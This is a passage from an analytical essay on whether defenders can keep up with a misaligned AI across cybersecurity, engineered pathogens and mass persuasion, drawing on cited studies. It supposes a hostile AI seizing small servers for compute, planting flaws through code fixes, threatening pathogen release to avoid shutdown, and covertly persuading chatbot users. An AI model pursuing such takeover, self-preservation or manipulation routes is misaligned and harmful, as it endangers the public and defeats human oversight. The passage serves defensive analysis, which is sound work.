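Here p is the chance of success, V the expected proceeds and c the cost. Suppose a small clinic would pay $20,000 and an attack has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, so the expected return is $1,000. A specialist whose time costs $5,000 would lose money on the attempt. An AI could make it for $85, the cost of one long attack in the UK institute's tests, so the clinic would become a worthwhile target even though its security had not changed.

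Cheap attacks also weaken Garfinkel and Dafoe's prediction that growing investment eventually favors the defender. That prediction applies only if the defender invests too. Murphy and Stone note that many companies raise their security spending mainly after a successful attack, which is too late if the first one does irreparable harm. Better tools may therefore strengthen the largest vendors but leave their customers worse off, because each fix a vendor publishes exposes customers who are slow to install it.

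A misaligned AI has even less reason than a criminal to spare weak targets. It may want computing power or a hidden place to run, and a small company's server offers both. Taking over a thousand clinics could give it a base for attacking better-protected targets, and could cause deaths if many clinics failed at once, though it would not give the AI control of a country.

The most practical way to help these organizations is to have someone else install their patches. Large cloud providers often fix flaws on their own machines without announcing them, which protects every customer at once. For a clinic that uses a hosted records system, the median patching time can fall from weeks to hours without any work by its staff. However, hosting does not cover the old or custom-built software that many organizations still run, and it makes the provider a much more valuable target.

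Wider access to strong models could also help. In October 2026 Anthropic opened a less restricted version of its models to critical infrastructure operators of any size, including regional hospitals and town utilities. Todd reports that the company aims to answer applications within days. But finding more flaws would do little for a hospital that has no time to install the fixes already available.

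### Removing whole classes of flaws

When defenders fix flaws one at a time, they have to find each one before an attacker does. Some defenses instead make a whole kind of mistake impossible or harmless, even if no one has found the individual instances.

Memory-safe programming languages are the most widely used example. In older languages such as C, a faulty program can read or write outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. Heartbleed was a flaw of this kind. Languages such as Rust check most programs before they run and stop them if they still try to go outside that memory, so the same mistake usually causes an error message or a crash instead of a leak.

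This would eliminate a large share of known flaws. Anthropic's dashboard lists 95 public CVE records for flaws its models found, and 65 are for memory errors of these types. The share is probably higher than in software generally, because many of the programs Anthropic scanned are written in C. Rewriting them all would take an enormous amount of work, though AI can do part of the translation.

The remaining flaws can be just as serious. One, in the encryption library wolfSSL, would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. VulnCheck knows of only two flaws credited to Anthropic that attackers have exploited. According to Todd, one let outsiders send commands to a website's database and the other let them forge a login session. Neither is a memory error, so a safer language alone would not have prevented either. Two cases are too few for a general rule, but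 they show that an attacker who can't exploit one class of flaw can exploit another.

Formal verification, in which engineers prove that a program obeys a mathematical specification, can cover more kinds of mistakes because the specification need not be limited to memory. In 2009 a team in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C. The proof had about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years, including tool development. The programs in the AI Cyber Challenge were together more than 6,000 times as long as seL4, so proofs for ordinary software depend on AI greatly reducing the work.

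The proof holds only under its assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler (the program that translates code for the machine) and some low-level code worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. A specification can also be incomplete. A bank's program may be proven to transfer money only on the account holder's instructions, but if the specification identifies the account holder by a password, a thief who steals the password can transfer money without violating the specification.

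Isolation limits the damage an attacker can do with a flaw. Each component runs in a closed compartment, so an intruder that takes over the one that displays images can't read passwords stored in another. But the walls between compartments are also software, and they can have flaws too. Anthropic's dashboard includes one in Firecracker, a program that separates virtual computers running on the same machine. That flaw could affect the machine outside the compartment. Firecracker is written mainly in Rust, but like most such programs it has to handle some memory in ways that the language cannot fully check. An isolation layer is much smaller than the software that runs inside it, which makes it a good candidate for formal proof.

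Hardware can set limits that software can't override. A spring-loaded valve releases pressure at a fixed point even if the control software has been hacked to keep it closed. A one-way link lets a power station send measurements out but can't carry instructions in. AI developers could protect model weights with a connection that is physically limited to sending out one gigabyte a day. Stealing one terabyte of weights would then take about 1,000 days, unless the attacker compressed them or someone carried a disk out of the building. The developer would also have to serve its users from other machines, which would need their own protection.

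### An attacker smarter than the designers

Even a very intelligent opponent can't disprove a true theorem or persuade a valve to open. Proofs and physical safeguards are therefore more promising against a smarter opponent than monitoring, which works only if the defender recognizes what the opponent is doing.

Intelligence does help attackers find assumptions that fail. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of attacks that could extract protected data from tiny timing differences in processors that had been in use for years. Programs could fully meet their specifications and still leak secrets, because the specifications did not cover timing. A more capable attacker would probably find other physical effects that people have not thought to specify.

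Designers can respond by keeping the assumptions few and simple, because it is easier to be sure that a cable is unplugged than that a complex processor leaks nothing through its timing. They can also layer barriers that rest on different assumptions, so that a hardware effect that defeats the isolation still leaves the one-way link intact. Such barriers make systems slower and less convenient, so they suit a power station or a store of model weights better than an ordinary office.

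### Stolen passwords, insiders and suppliers

An attacker with a valid password can enter a system that has no software flaws. At one bank in Project Glasswing, a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to arrange a transfer of $1.5 million. The fraud did not depend on a flaw in the bank's software. Mythos Preview, the defender's AI, helped the bank detect and stop the payment. Physical security keys would make many stolen passwords useless, but they would not stop an attacker who has the help of an employee with a key and the right to use it.

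A patch may also arrive after attackers have broken in. When Citrix fixed two flaws in its NetScaler network devices in September 2026, attackers were already exploiting them. Charles Carmakal of the security company Mandiant advised customers to look for signs of a break-in before patching, because an update fixes the flaws but may not remove an attacker who is already inside.

Installing updates quickly can harm the defender if an attacker has compromised the supplier. In 2020 SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, unknowingly distributed an update to which Russian intelligence had added a back door, and about 18,000 customers installed it. Security products carry the same danger because they often have wide access. Anthropic's findings include flaws in the antivirus program ClamAV and in Suricata, which monitors networks for intruders.

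AI models are also becoming suppliers of code. If one model writes fixes for thousands of programs and is secretly hostile, it could spread new weaknesses faster than any human intruder could, and overworked maintainers would be tempted to accept its fixes with little checking. Maintainers could have models from other developers review each change, keep changes small enough for a person to understand, and ask for proofs when the software is important enough. These checks would slow repair, the step where defenders already lose the most time.

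## Engineered pathogens: prevention, detection and physical protection

A software company can send a repair to a million machines overnight. Protecting a million people from a pathogen takes longer, because someone has to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine or drug and then deliver it to each person. During that time, the pathogen can keep spreading without further help from the attacker.

This contrast is the main reason many researchers, including Anthropic head Dario Amodei, think biology favors the attacker. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* quotes him as writing that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology", though he thinks future technology might shift the balance toward defense.

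### The study behind the claim

Bengio and colleagues write that offense currently seems to have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. They cite one study for this, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and three co-authors at RAND. Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarizes the study's five comparisons.

| Comparison | Side it favors | Reason |
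|---|---|---|
| Speed | Attacker | A pathogen multiplies exponentially, while a vaccine has to go through discovery, trials, approval and production |
| Cost | Attacker | An attack might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but vaccines, stockpiles and staff cost billions |
| Range of threats | Attacker | There are over 1,500 known human pathogens, and the attacker picks one, along with the time and place |
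| Tolerance for failure | Attacker | An attacker can fail and try again, while one failure of defense could be catastrophic |
| Access to tools and knowledge | Defender | Governments and companies have more money and better laboratories, and attackers have to work in secret |

The comparisons are qualitative, so the four-to-one split does not measure how large the advantage is. The third and fourth are versions of the one-success argument and depend on its premises. The study is also not mainly about AI. The expectation that AI will make things worse rests largely on the last row, because AI could give attackers knowledge that only well-funded defenders have now. A capable misaligned AI might have that knowledge from the start, but it would still lack the laboratories and have to work in secret.

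Defense can be possible even when it is expensive. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity grantmaking at the foundation Coefficient Giving, made this point in a 2025 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. After the September 11 attacks, the United States spent well over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine for its whole population. Researchers later made horsepox, a related virus, for about $100,000. By this measure, the attacker has a cost advantage of about 10,000 to 1.

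But an attacker can also have the advantage in that no amount of defensive spending will stop the attack, as with nuclear missiles before missile defense existed. Snyder-Beattie thinks this is not true of biology. He imagines ten people in ten connected boxes, where the attacker infects the first person. The defender may be unable to save that person, but can build a wall to protect the other nine. Pathogens cannot get through walls, and they are so small that heat, ultraviolet light or chemicals easily destroy them.

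The ratio of defense costs to attack costs is alarming if defenders need a separate vaccine for every pathogen an AI might choose, but it matters much less for physical barriers, which work against all of them. A country might also be able to afford its defense even if it costs 10,000 times as much as the attack.

### How much AI helps a human attacker

Researchers cannot safely or legally test whether AI helps people make a biological weapon, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. AI models do very well on written tests. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures.

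In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ability helps novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and gave the other 76 only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that together stood in for producing a virus.

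Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within the range of chance. Sixty-nine percent of people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it, and more people with AI reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

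The trial is better at ruling out a very large effect than a moderate one. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know which questions to ask or recognize a wrong answer, and that some skills are easier to learn by watching. They warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Developers have since replaced all the models it used with more capable ones.

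AI companies judge their own models against thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic first released a model under its stricter safeguards in 2025. Its tests had not shown that the model, Claude Opus 4, reached the threshold for help with weapons, but the company could not rule it out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its GPT-5 reasoning model. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the next threshold, for novel chemical or biological weapons. These judgments are useful warnings, but when a company does not report that its model crossed a threshold, that is weaker evidence of safety than an independent test would be.

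Specialized biological AI tools have received less attention. One survey cited by Bengio and colleagues found that only 3 percent of 375 such tools had any safeguards.

### Who would do the physical work for an AI

The trial and the thresholds both measure how much a model helps a person who wants the result, so neither establishes what an autonomous AI could do. A hostile AI would be pursuing the result itself, and would need people or machines to do the laboratory work.

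The AI could be more dangerous than the trial suggests because it would not depend on a novice to ask the right question, and it could look for experienced workers, who might not know what they were working on. Snyder-Beattie says that most scientists at a large plague institute in the Soviet biological weapons program thought they were helping to prevent the disease, while a small inner circle used their results for weapons. AI agents can also operate some laboratory equipment directly.

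Physical work slows an AI down and makes its activity harder to hide. The AI has to buy materials, find somewhere to use them, and rely on what workers and instruments report. Experiments take time, however many copies of the AI are running. Each supplier, payment and employee also gives defenders a chance to notice something, a chance they do not have when an AI searches for software flaws on its own computers.

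An AI that needs people to run power stations has a reason not to start a pandemic. But Snyder-Beattie says it might gamble on weakening humanity and rebuilding afterwards. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, adds that it might threaten to release a pathogen to deter people from shutting it down. Snyder-Beattie thinks good protection would make biological weapons less attractive to an AI, since it gains little from a weapon that people can withstand. Biological weapons also make poor threats because nobody can test them reliably beforehand.

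### Screening DNA orders

*Delay, Detect, Defend*, a 2022 paper by MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, provides the best-known framework for these defenses. Esvelt expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to cause new pandemics on their own. He recommended delaying the misuse of biotechnology, detecting threats reliably and preventing nearly all infections. The last step aims to eliminate the virus while food, water, power, law enforcement and healthcare keep going, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

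Screening DNA orders is part of prevention. Many laboratories buy custom DNA from specialized companies. A company that screens compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. An expert reviews any order that looks suspicious before it ships. Software does most of the checking, so screening is cheap compared with a vaccine stockpile, though expert reviews and customer checks take staff time.

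The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen orders, has long said its members hold about 80 percent of the market. That figure is old and self-reported. It is also a poor measure of the chance of stopping an attacker, who can look for a supplier among the other 20 percent. Universal screening would therefore help much more than the small increase in coverage suggests. In 2025 Snyder-Beattie's team was still funding work to get screening into regulation.

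Some companies do not want to reveal their customers' orders, and a public list of dangerous sequences could be misused. GCSP's *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023) mentions that Esvelt's group is using cryptography to make screening secure and universal. In principle, a company could then check an order without seeing the list or showing the order to anyone else.

AI design tools may help attackers by producing a dangerous sequence that does not resemble anything on the screening list, while other AI tools can help defenders by predicting what an unfamiliar sequence would do. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that screening software had missed some AI-designed variants of toxins. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the variants most likely to work. Snyder-Beattie thinks that checking a design should ultimately be easier than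 creating it, just as checking the answer to a hard puzzle is easier than solving it. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it holds for biology.

Governments could also restrict the data that such tools learn from. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a researcher named Guerra, discussing a RAND roadmap, proposes tiered access that would let legitimate scientists use the datasets that are easiest to misuse. Companies already keep much of their data private, so the main concern is open data from universities, and restricting it could slow medical research. Such limits would be less effective against an AI that had already learned from the data or could steal it.

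Even perfect screening would miss an attacker who did not need to order DNA, such as someone with access to an existing sample. Snyder-Beattie estimates that getting around screening and acquiring the necessary expertise might raise the cost of an attack from $100,000 to $1 million. That would stop many individuals but probably not an AI with plenty of stolen money. Against such an AI, the larger benefit of screening is that a rejected order may alert someone.

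### Looking for pathogens in wastewater and air

Doctors usually discover a new disease when several patients have symptoms that ordinary tests cannot explain. This can work quickly. According to Snyder-Beattie, scientists sequenced the COVID-19 virus within two weeks of the first known cluster in Wuhan. But this method fails if symptoms appear late or look like flu. HIV spread for decades before anyone identified it in the 1980s.

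In metagenomic sequencing, laboratories read the genetic material in a sample, filter out what they expect to find and look for anything unusual that is becoming more common, so detection does not depend on symptoms or on a test for a particular disease. In 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Snyder-Beattie's team funds, was analyzing wastewater from more than 20 areas of the United States and nasal swabs from Boston subway riders. In one Missouri city it found influenza C, which few laboratories test for, at about the same level as the better-known influenza A. SecureBio, an organization Esvelt co-founded, also lists work on sampling indoor air for viruses.

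In 2025 Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of the year this system would detect a new pathogen before it had infected about 1 percent of the population, which he called "not very good". In the United States, 1 percent is about 3.4 million people. If infections double every four days from a single case, it takes about 87 days to reach that number. Detection at 0.1 percent would come about 13 days sooner but, as Wiblin points out, would require roughly ten times as much scanning.

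Ten times the work would gain only thirteen days, but the response would begin with a tenth as many infections. Snyder-Beattie also considers what a government might spend on the response in an existential emergency. If the United States devoted half of its $30 trillion economy to it, close to the share it devoted to the Second World War, it would spend about $40 billion a day, which makes even a large monitoring network cheap by comparison.

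AI can help sort through vast amounts of genetic data and distinguish unusual sequences from new but harmless ones. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, expect AI to improve both detection and crisis response, but also to enable more sophisticated weapons. A designed pathogen might resemble nothing in the databases, which could hide its origin or make it stand out.

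Monitoring can fail in other ways. Laboratories often remove common bacteria from samples to make viruses easier to find, but this could also remove a dangerous bacterium that looks ordinary. An outbreak that starts in a place without monitoring may go unnoticed until it reaches a hospital or a monitored city. Testing airplane wastewater could help detect pathogens carried by international travelers, because the wastewater is cold and contains detergent, which helps preserve genetic material. Detection prevents infections only if someone acts on it before the outbreak becomes too large to contain.

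### Vaccines within 100 days

The 100 Days Mission, which G7 leaders endorsed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for emergency approval and large-scale production within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. Meeting the target would probably save many lives in a natural pandemic, but nobody has yet met it with an entirely new pathogen.

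If infections double every four days, they double 25 times in 100 days, which multiplies them by about 34 million. At that rate, a hundred undetected cases would become more than three billion. Growth would slow before then, as people changed their behavior and fewer were left to infect, but the outbreak would still spread too fast for any vaccine to keep up.

In another interview with 80,000 Hours, Esvelt notes that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States in the 100 days after scientists first sequenced it. A pathogen deliberately released in several places at once could spread faster. He concludes that a vaccine in 100 days would be much too late to stop such an attack.

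AI may speed up the design of vaccines and drugs, but it can do less to shorten the trials that check volunteers for immunity and side effects, or the time needed to produce and deliver billions of doses. Turner recommends treatments that work against many pathogens and faster regulatory reviews. Reviewers can save time by preparing before an outbreak, but if they waive too much testing, people may receive an ineffective vaccine or lose trust in vaccines that work.

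If several different pathogens were released together, each might need its own vaccine, and the vaccines would compete for the same trial sites and factories. Vaccines are therefore more promising for ending an emergency than for protecting people in its first weeks. Snyder-Beattie's plan reflects this by using respirators, protected buildings and detection until medical treatments are ready.

### How much transmission defenders have to prevent

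Buying time is easier than it sounds, because defenders don't have to prevent every infection. If each case infects three others and protection cuts transmission by 70 percent, each case infects only 0.9 others and the outbreak shrinks. In general, an outbreak in which each case would otherwise infect R others shrinks if defenders cut transmission by more than:

1 − 1/R

This is 67 percent for R = 3 and 93 percent for a disease as contagious as measles, which has an R of about 15.

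The table shows how different levels of protection affect an outbreak that starts with 100 current infections and, without protection, doubles every four days and has an R of 3. It assumes that protection begins immediately and does not change the time between one infection and the next.

| Cut in transmission | People each case infects | Current infections after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | More than 3 billion |
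| 50% | 1.5 | About 60,000 |
| 60% | 1.2 | About 1,800 |
| 70% | 0.9 | About 19 |
| 80% | 0.6 | Fewer than 1 |

Even protection that fails to stop the outbreak makes a vaccine far more useful. With a 50 percent cut, the epidemic would still be serious after 100 days, but most people would not yet have been infected. The results are much worse if protection starts late. If people put on respirators only after 40 days, ten doublings will already have turned 100 infections into about 100,000.

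### Respirators

Snyder-Beattie's case for low-tech protection starts with the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. He says it removes about 99 percent of particles, fits around 90 percent of faces without training, and works for six months before it needs new filters. It keeps for about 20 years in storage. Versions without an open valve also filter what the wearer breathes out. When an infected person and the person next to them both wear one, the second person breathes in about one ten-thousandth as many particles as they would if neither wore one.

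Respirators of this kind cost about $50 each in 2025. Snyder-Beattie was reasonably confident that mass production could lower the price to $10. One for every American would then cost about $3.4 billion, or $170 million a year over 20 years. He compared this with the roughly $10 billion a year the United States spends on missile defense. Covering 30 million essential workers would cost about $300 million, which private donors could pay.

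Coverage was still low when he made this case. His team had not yet built a stockpile for the public and was looking for someone to run a nonprofit that would make and distribute the respirators. His estimates of price and speed may be optimistic, since he funds this work and used the interview to recruit for it. But making a simple mask carries much less technical risk than inventing a drug.

Respirators remain useful even if defenders cannot trust their AI systems, because AI adds little to this defense beyond some help with design and logistics.

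A bigger uncertainty is whether people would wear the masks, which collect condensation, make it harder to talk, and don't seal properly over a beard. Many healthcare workers dislike them. People might put up with these problems if the disease killed most of those it infected, and Snyder-Beattie points out that some countries contained SARS, which was deadlier than COVID-19. That argument is weaker for a disease whose symptoms appear long after infection, since people would have to wear the masks before they had seen anyone get sick.

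A simple model shows how much compliance defenders need. Suppose people wear respirators during a share w of their risky contacts, independently of what the other person does, and each respirator blocks 99 percent of particles in both directions. If the risk of infection is proportional to the number of particles, the share of transmission that remains is:

(1 − 0.99w)²

With R = 3, the outbreak starts to shrink once w exceeds about 43 percent. The assumption of independence makes this threshold too optimistic, because people take their masks off in the same places. If 40 percent of transmission happens at home, where everyone eats and sleeps without a respirator, each case would still infect 1.2 others even with perfect compliance elsewhere. The real number would be somewhat lower, since a household soon runs out of people to infect, but defenders also need clean indoor air to reduce transmission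 where people don't wear respirators.

### Cleaning the air in buildings

Snyder-Beattie considers filtration the simplest way to protect a building. A fan can blow air in through a fine filter, which keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside and stops unfiltered air from coming in through cracks. Hospitals and facilities for laboratory mice without working immune systems already do this. He says about 60 percent of American houses have heating fans strong enough to push air through such filters, and people might be able to improvise more filters from fiberglass insulation. His team had worked this out only on paper, and nobody had tested whether ordinary families could seal their homes well enough, get enough oxygen and keep the fans running.

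Filters in schools and offices are closer to normal practice. If they run all the time, they can reduce ordinary colds and flu and act against a new pathogen before anyone knows about it. Their main weakness is close contact, since one person may breathe in what another has just breathed out before the air reaches the filter.

Glycol vapors are a cheaper emergency option. Stage fog machines use these chemicals, and the gas industry already uses large amounts of one of them. Studies in the 1940s, some of them in military barracks, found that the vapors could reduce airborne pathogens by a factor of up to 10,000. Snyder-Beattie expects a factor of about 30 when air is moving in and out of a room. He believes the vapors are very safe but wants more research on long-term exposure, and says nobody has worked out how to distribute them in an emergency.

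Far-ultraviolet light also kills airborne pathogens in occupied rooms. Its wavelength is shorter than that of ordinary germicidal lamps, so it barely penetrates the outer layer of the skin or the surface of the eye. The light works continuously and can reach the air between two people talking. But the lamps are still expensive and rare. They can also produce small amounts of ozone, so rooms need adequate ventilation. Snyder-Beattie wants more trials and wider use but does not expect the lamps to be everywhere within two years.

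People can disinfect surfaces with bleach or alcohol, because surface disinfectants don't have to be safe to breathe. Snyder-Beattie calculates that the United States produces enough ethanol to disinfect the main surfaces in its homes about once a day.

All of these measures depend on electricity, deliveries or supplies bought in advance. If an AI attacked the power grid at the same time, fans and lamps would stop, but respirators would keep working. This is a reason to stockpile respirators first, even if clean indoor air brings greater everyday benefits.

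### Can physical protection cover every route?

Defensive saturation, Garfinkel and Dafoe's condition that enough investment covers every point of attack, looks impossible if each pathogen counts as a separate point, but more achievable if the points are the routes into the body. There are only a few such routes: air, food and water, broken skin, the eyes and other mucous membranes, and insect bites. A filter that stops particles of a certain size does so whatever pathogen they carry.

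Air is the most important route of infection. Snyder-Beattie estimates that the lungs have about 10,000 times the surface area of the eyes, and people can improvise eye protection much more easily than a good respirator. Societies already protect food and water, and healthy skin keeps out most pathogens.

Physical protection therefore comes closer to saturation than vaccines do, but doesn't fully reach it. People have to eat, sleep and care for the sick, and a filter that stops 99 percent of particles lets 1 percent through. Unlike software defense, where one unfixed flaw may be enough for an attacker, physical protection against diseases that spread from person to person doesn't have to be perfect. One infection cannot cause a pandemic if each case infects fewer than one other person on average.

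This also limits what an attacker gains from several releases at once. At R = 3 and a four-day doubling time, ten times as many initial infections bring every stage of the outbreak forward by 13 days. When R is below 1, the harm grows only in proportion to the size of the attack. At R = 0.9, each initial infection leads to about ten cases in total, including itself, so 1,000 initial infections lead to about 10,000 cases. At R = 0.6, they lead to about 2,500. Releasing different pathogens together would overwhelm vaccine developers but would not make the filters less effective.

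An AI that understood this would look for another route or wait until people stopped wearing masks. Defenders would have to keep the reduction above the threshold for as long as new releases were possible, which could be years if they could not find the attacker. Clean indoor air suits this better than respirators, because people can live with it indefinitely.

### Crops and mirror life

Physical protection for people does not protect crops or livestock. An AI could attack these without infecting anyone, and farmers cannot filter the air around wheat on a useful scale. A plant disease could destroy the food supply even if people's respirators worked perfectly. It would usually take longer than a human pandemic to cause mass deaths, which leaves more time to respond.

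Mirror life could threaten people and food at the same time. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same forms for its DNA and proteins, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such an organism, allowing it to cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create one, which they thought was at least a decade away from being possible.

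Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that releasing a mirror bacterium would be catastrophic at more than 10 percent but not more than 80 percent. The bacterium could use fewer kinds of nutrients than ordinary bacteria and would probably adapt more slowly, so it might remain rare in the soil. But even small amounts everywhere could endanger anyone without working immunity. Antibiotics would not be enough. Snyder-Beattie estimates that the entire US production would cover only about 10 percent of the population, and people might have to take them daily for life.

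People could catch the bacterium from their surroundings without meeting an infected person, so preventing 70 percent of infections would not end the threat as it could in an ordinary outbreak. Everyone would need clean air for as long as the bacterium survived outside, and a respirator that removes 99 percent of particles might not be enough if concentrations were high.

Prevention is much more promising than for known pathogens because the organism doesn't exist yet. Snyder-Beattie says that most of the scientists who once wanted to build it now oppose doing so, and that some estimate it would cost around $500 million. He thinks this new consensus has already reduced the risk by a factor of two to four. Scientists still have to decide how much of the preparatory research to stop. A hostile AI would not respect their decision, but the less of this research people have done, the more laboratory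 work the AI would have to arrange in secret.

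## Mass persuasion and the manipulation of key people

A hostile AI could try to win over one person with the right access, or it could try to change what a whole population believes, for instance about whether to shut it down. The one-success argument fits the manipulation of key people well, because the AI needs to corrupt only one of them. It mostly does not apply to mass persuasion, which takes millions of successes, because one converted voter gives the attacker almost nothing.

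Mass persuasion is also hard to hide. People show each other the messages they receive, journalists write about them, and opponents reply. Very close votes are an exception because a few hundred people can decide them. In 2000, 537 votes in Florida decided the US presidential election. But an AI that swung an election would still face courts, opposition parties and the next election.

### What makes chatbots persuasive

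Most of the evidence is about mass persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that tried to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A control group had no such conversation.

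The models persuaded best when the researchers told them to provide facts and evidence. With that instruction they moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing the issue in terms of people's moral values worked less well than either. Tailoring the conversation to a person's views and background added less than half a point on average, so the experiments give little support to the common fear that AI will persuade people by exploiting their personal data.

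Special training had a larger effect. The researchers had a small open-weight model write at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, matching a 2024 version of the much larger GPT-4o. An attacker therefore doesn't need the newest model to be persuasive.

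The most persuasive settings also tended to be the least accurate. Fact-checks rated 81 percent of all the models' claims as accurate. For a newer version of GPT-4o, the share was only 62 percent when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model told to invent information made more false claims but persuaded no better.

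### Champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, were paid to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI models did. The models beat professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

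The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes and how fast. The models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, did not significantly improve the debaters. But when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Officials who deal with unfamiliar AI systems could therefore accept only short messages and wait before answering them, though nobody has tested whether this would protect them.

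In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence. Donating is real behavior, but giving away a few pence is very different from handing over a password.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Presenting facts about the issue, the best way to change opinions, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The effect on signing came mostly from people who already supported the cause. An AI seeking an accomplice may therefore do better to find someone who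 already sympathizes with it than to convert a loyal employee.

### How long the effects last

Several teams followed up with their participants. Their experiments used different models, topics and scales, so the results in the table don't form a single curve of decline.

| Experiment | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, UK political issues | Full effect of a conversation with GPT-4o | 36 to 42% of it left after one month |
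| Chen and colleagues, 2025, US immigration policy | 0.36 points on a five-point scale | 0.21 points after five weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, UK political issues | 12.9 points on a 100-point scale | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, donations | About 21 pence of £1 | No detectable effect after four and a half months |

An AI that wants to change public opinion would have to keep talking to people until they vote or protest, while one that wants a password only needs someone to stay persuaded until they type it. Institutions can use this difference by requiring a waiting period before irreversible decisions, so that the first impression fades and the person may mention the conversation to a colleague. However, an attacker can respond by inventing an emergency to pressure the person into skipping the wait.

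### Outside a paid experiment

The participants in these experiments were paid for their attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) argues that persuasion requires people to receive a message and then accept it. In its experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots persuaded about as well as videos and campaign advertisements. After adding the cost of getting people's attention, the paper estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for a traditional one. But traditional campaigns could reach large numbers of people much more easily. The chatbots ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, so the estimate probably understates how persuasive today's models would be once they had someone's attention.

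An AI can produce its side of a million conversations cheaply, but people still have to spend time on theirs. Political conversations in the 2026 experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and most people would not spend that long arguing about politics with a stranger. At that length, one conversation with each of 50 million voters would take almost 12 million hours of their time.

This obstacle is much smaller for an AI that people already use as an assistant. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and a misaligned chatbot could bring up its cause a little at a time in conversations that its users started. Researchers have not established whether repeated conversations would make the effect last or grow, but in a slow takeover the attacker would have years to test this.

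### Does truth have an advantage?

If facts persuade people, true claims should be easier to defend, because more good evidence supports them. In an early, encouraging experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them counterevidence. Their belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect was still there two months later. Many psychologists had thought that evidence could almost never change such people's minds.

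The same three researchers repeated the result with 2,193 people in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). Belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 in one experiment and 14.6 in another, compared with 1.4 points among people who chatted about something unrelated. The researchers also removed possible causes one at a time. Making the AI's replies half as long, or presenting the exchange as a debate, did not detectably weaken the effect. When they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, the reduction shrank to 3.8 points. This is good evidence that the AI's evidence and reasoning caused most of the effect, although a replication by an unrelated team would be stronger.

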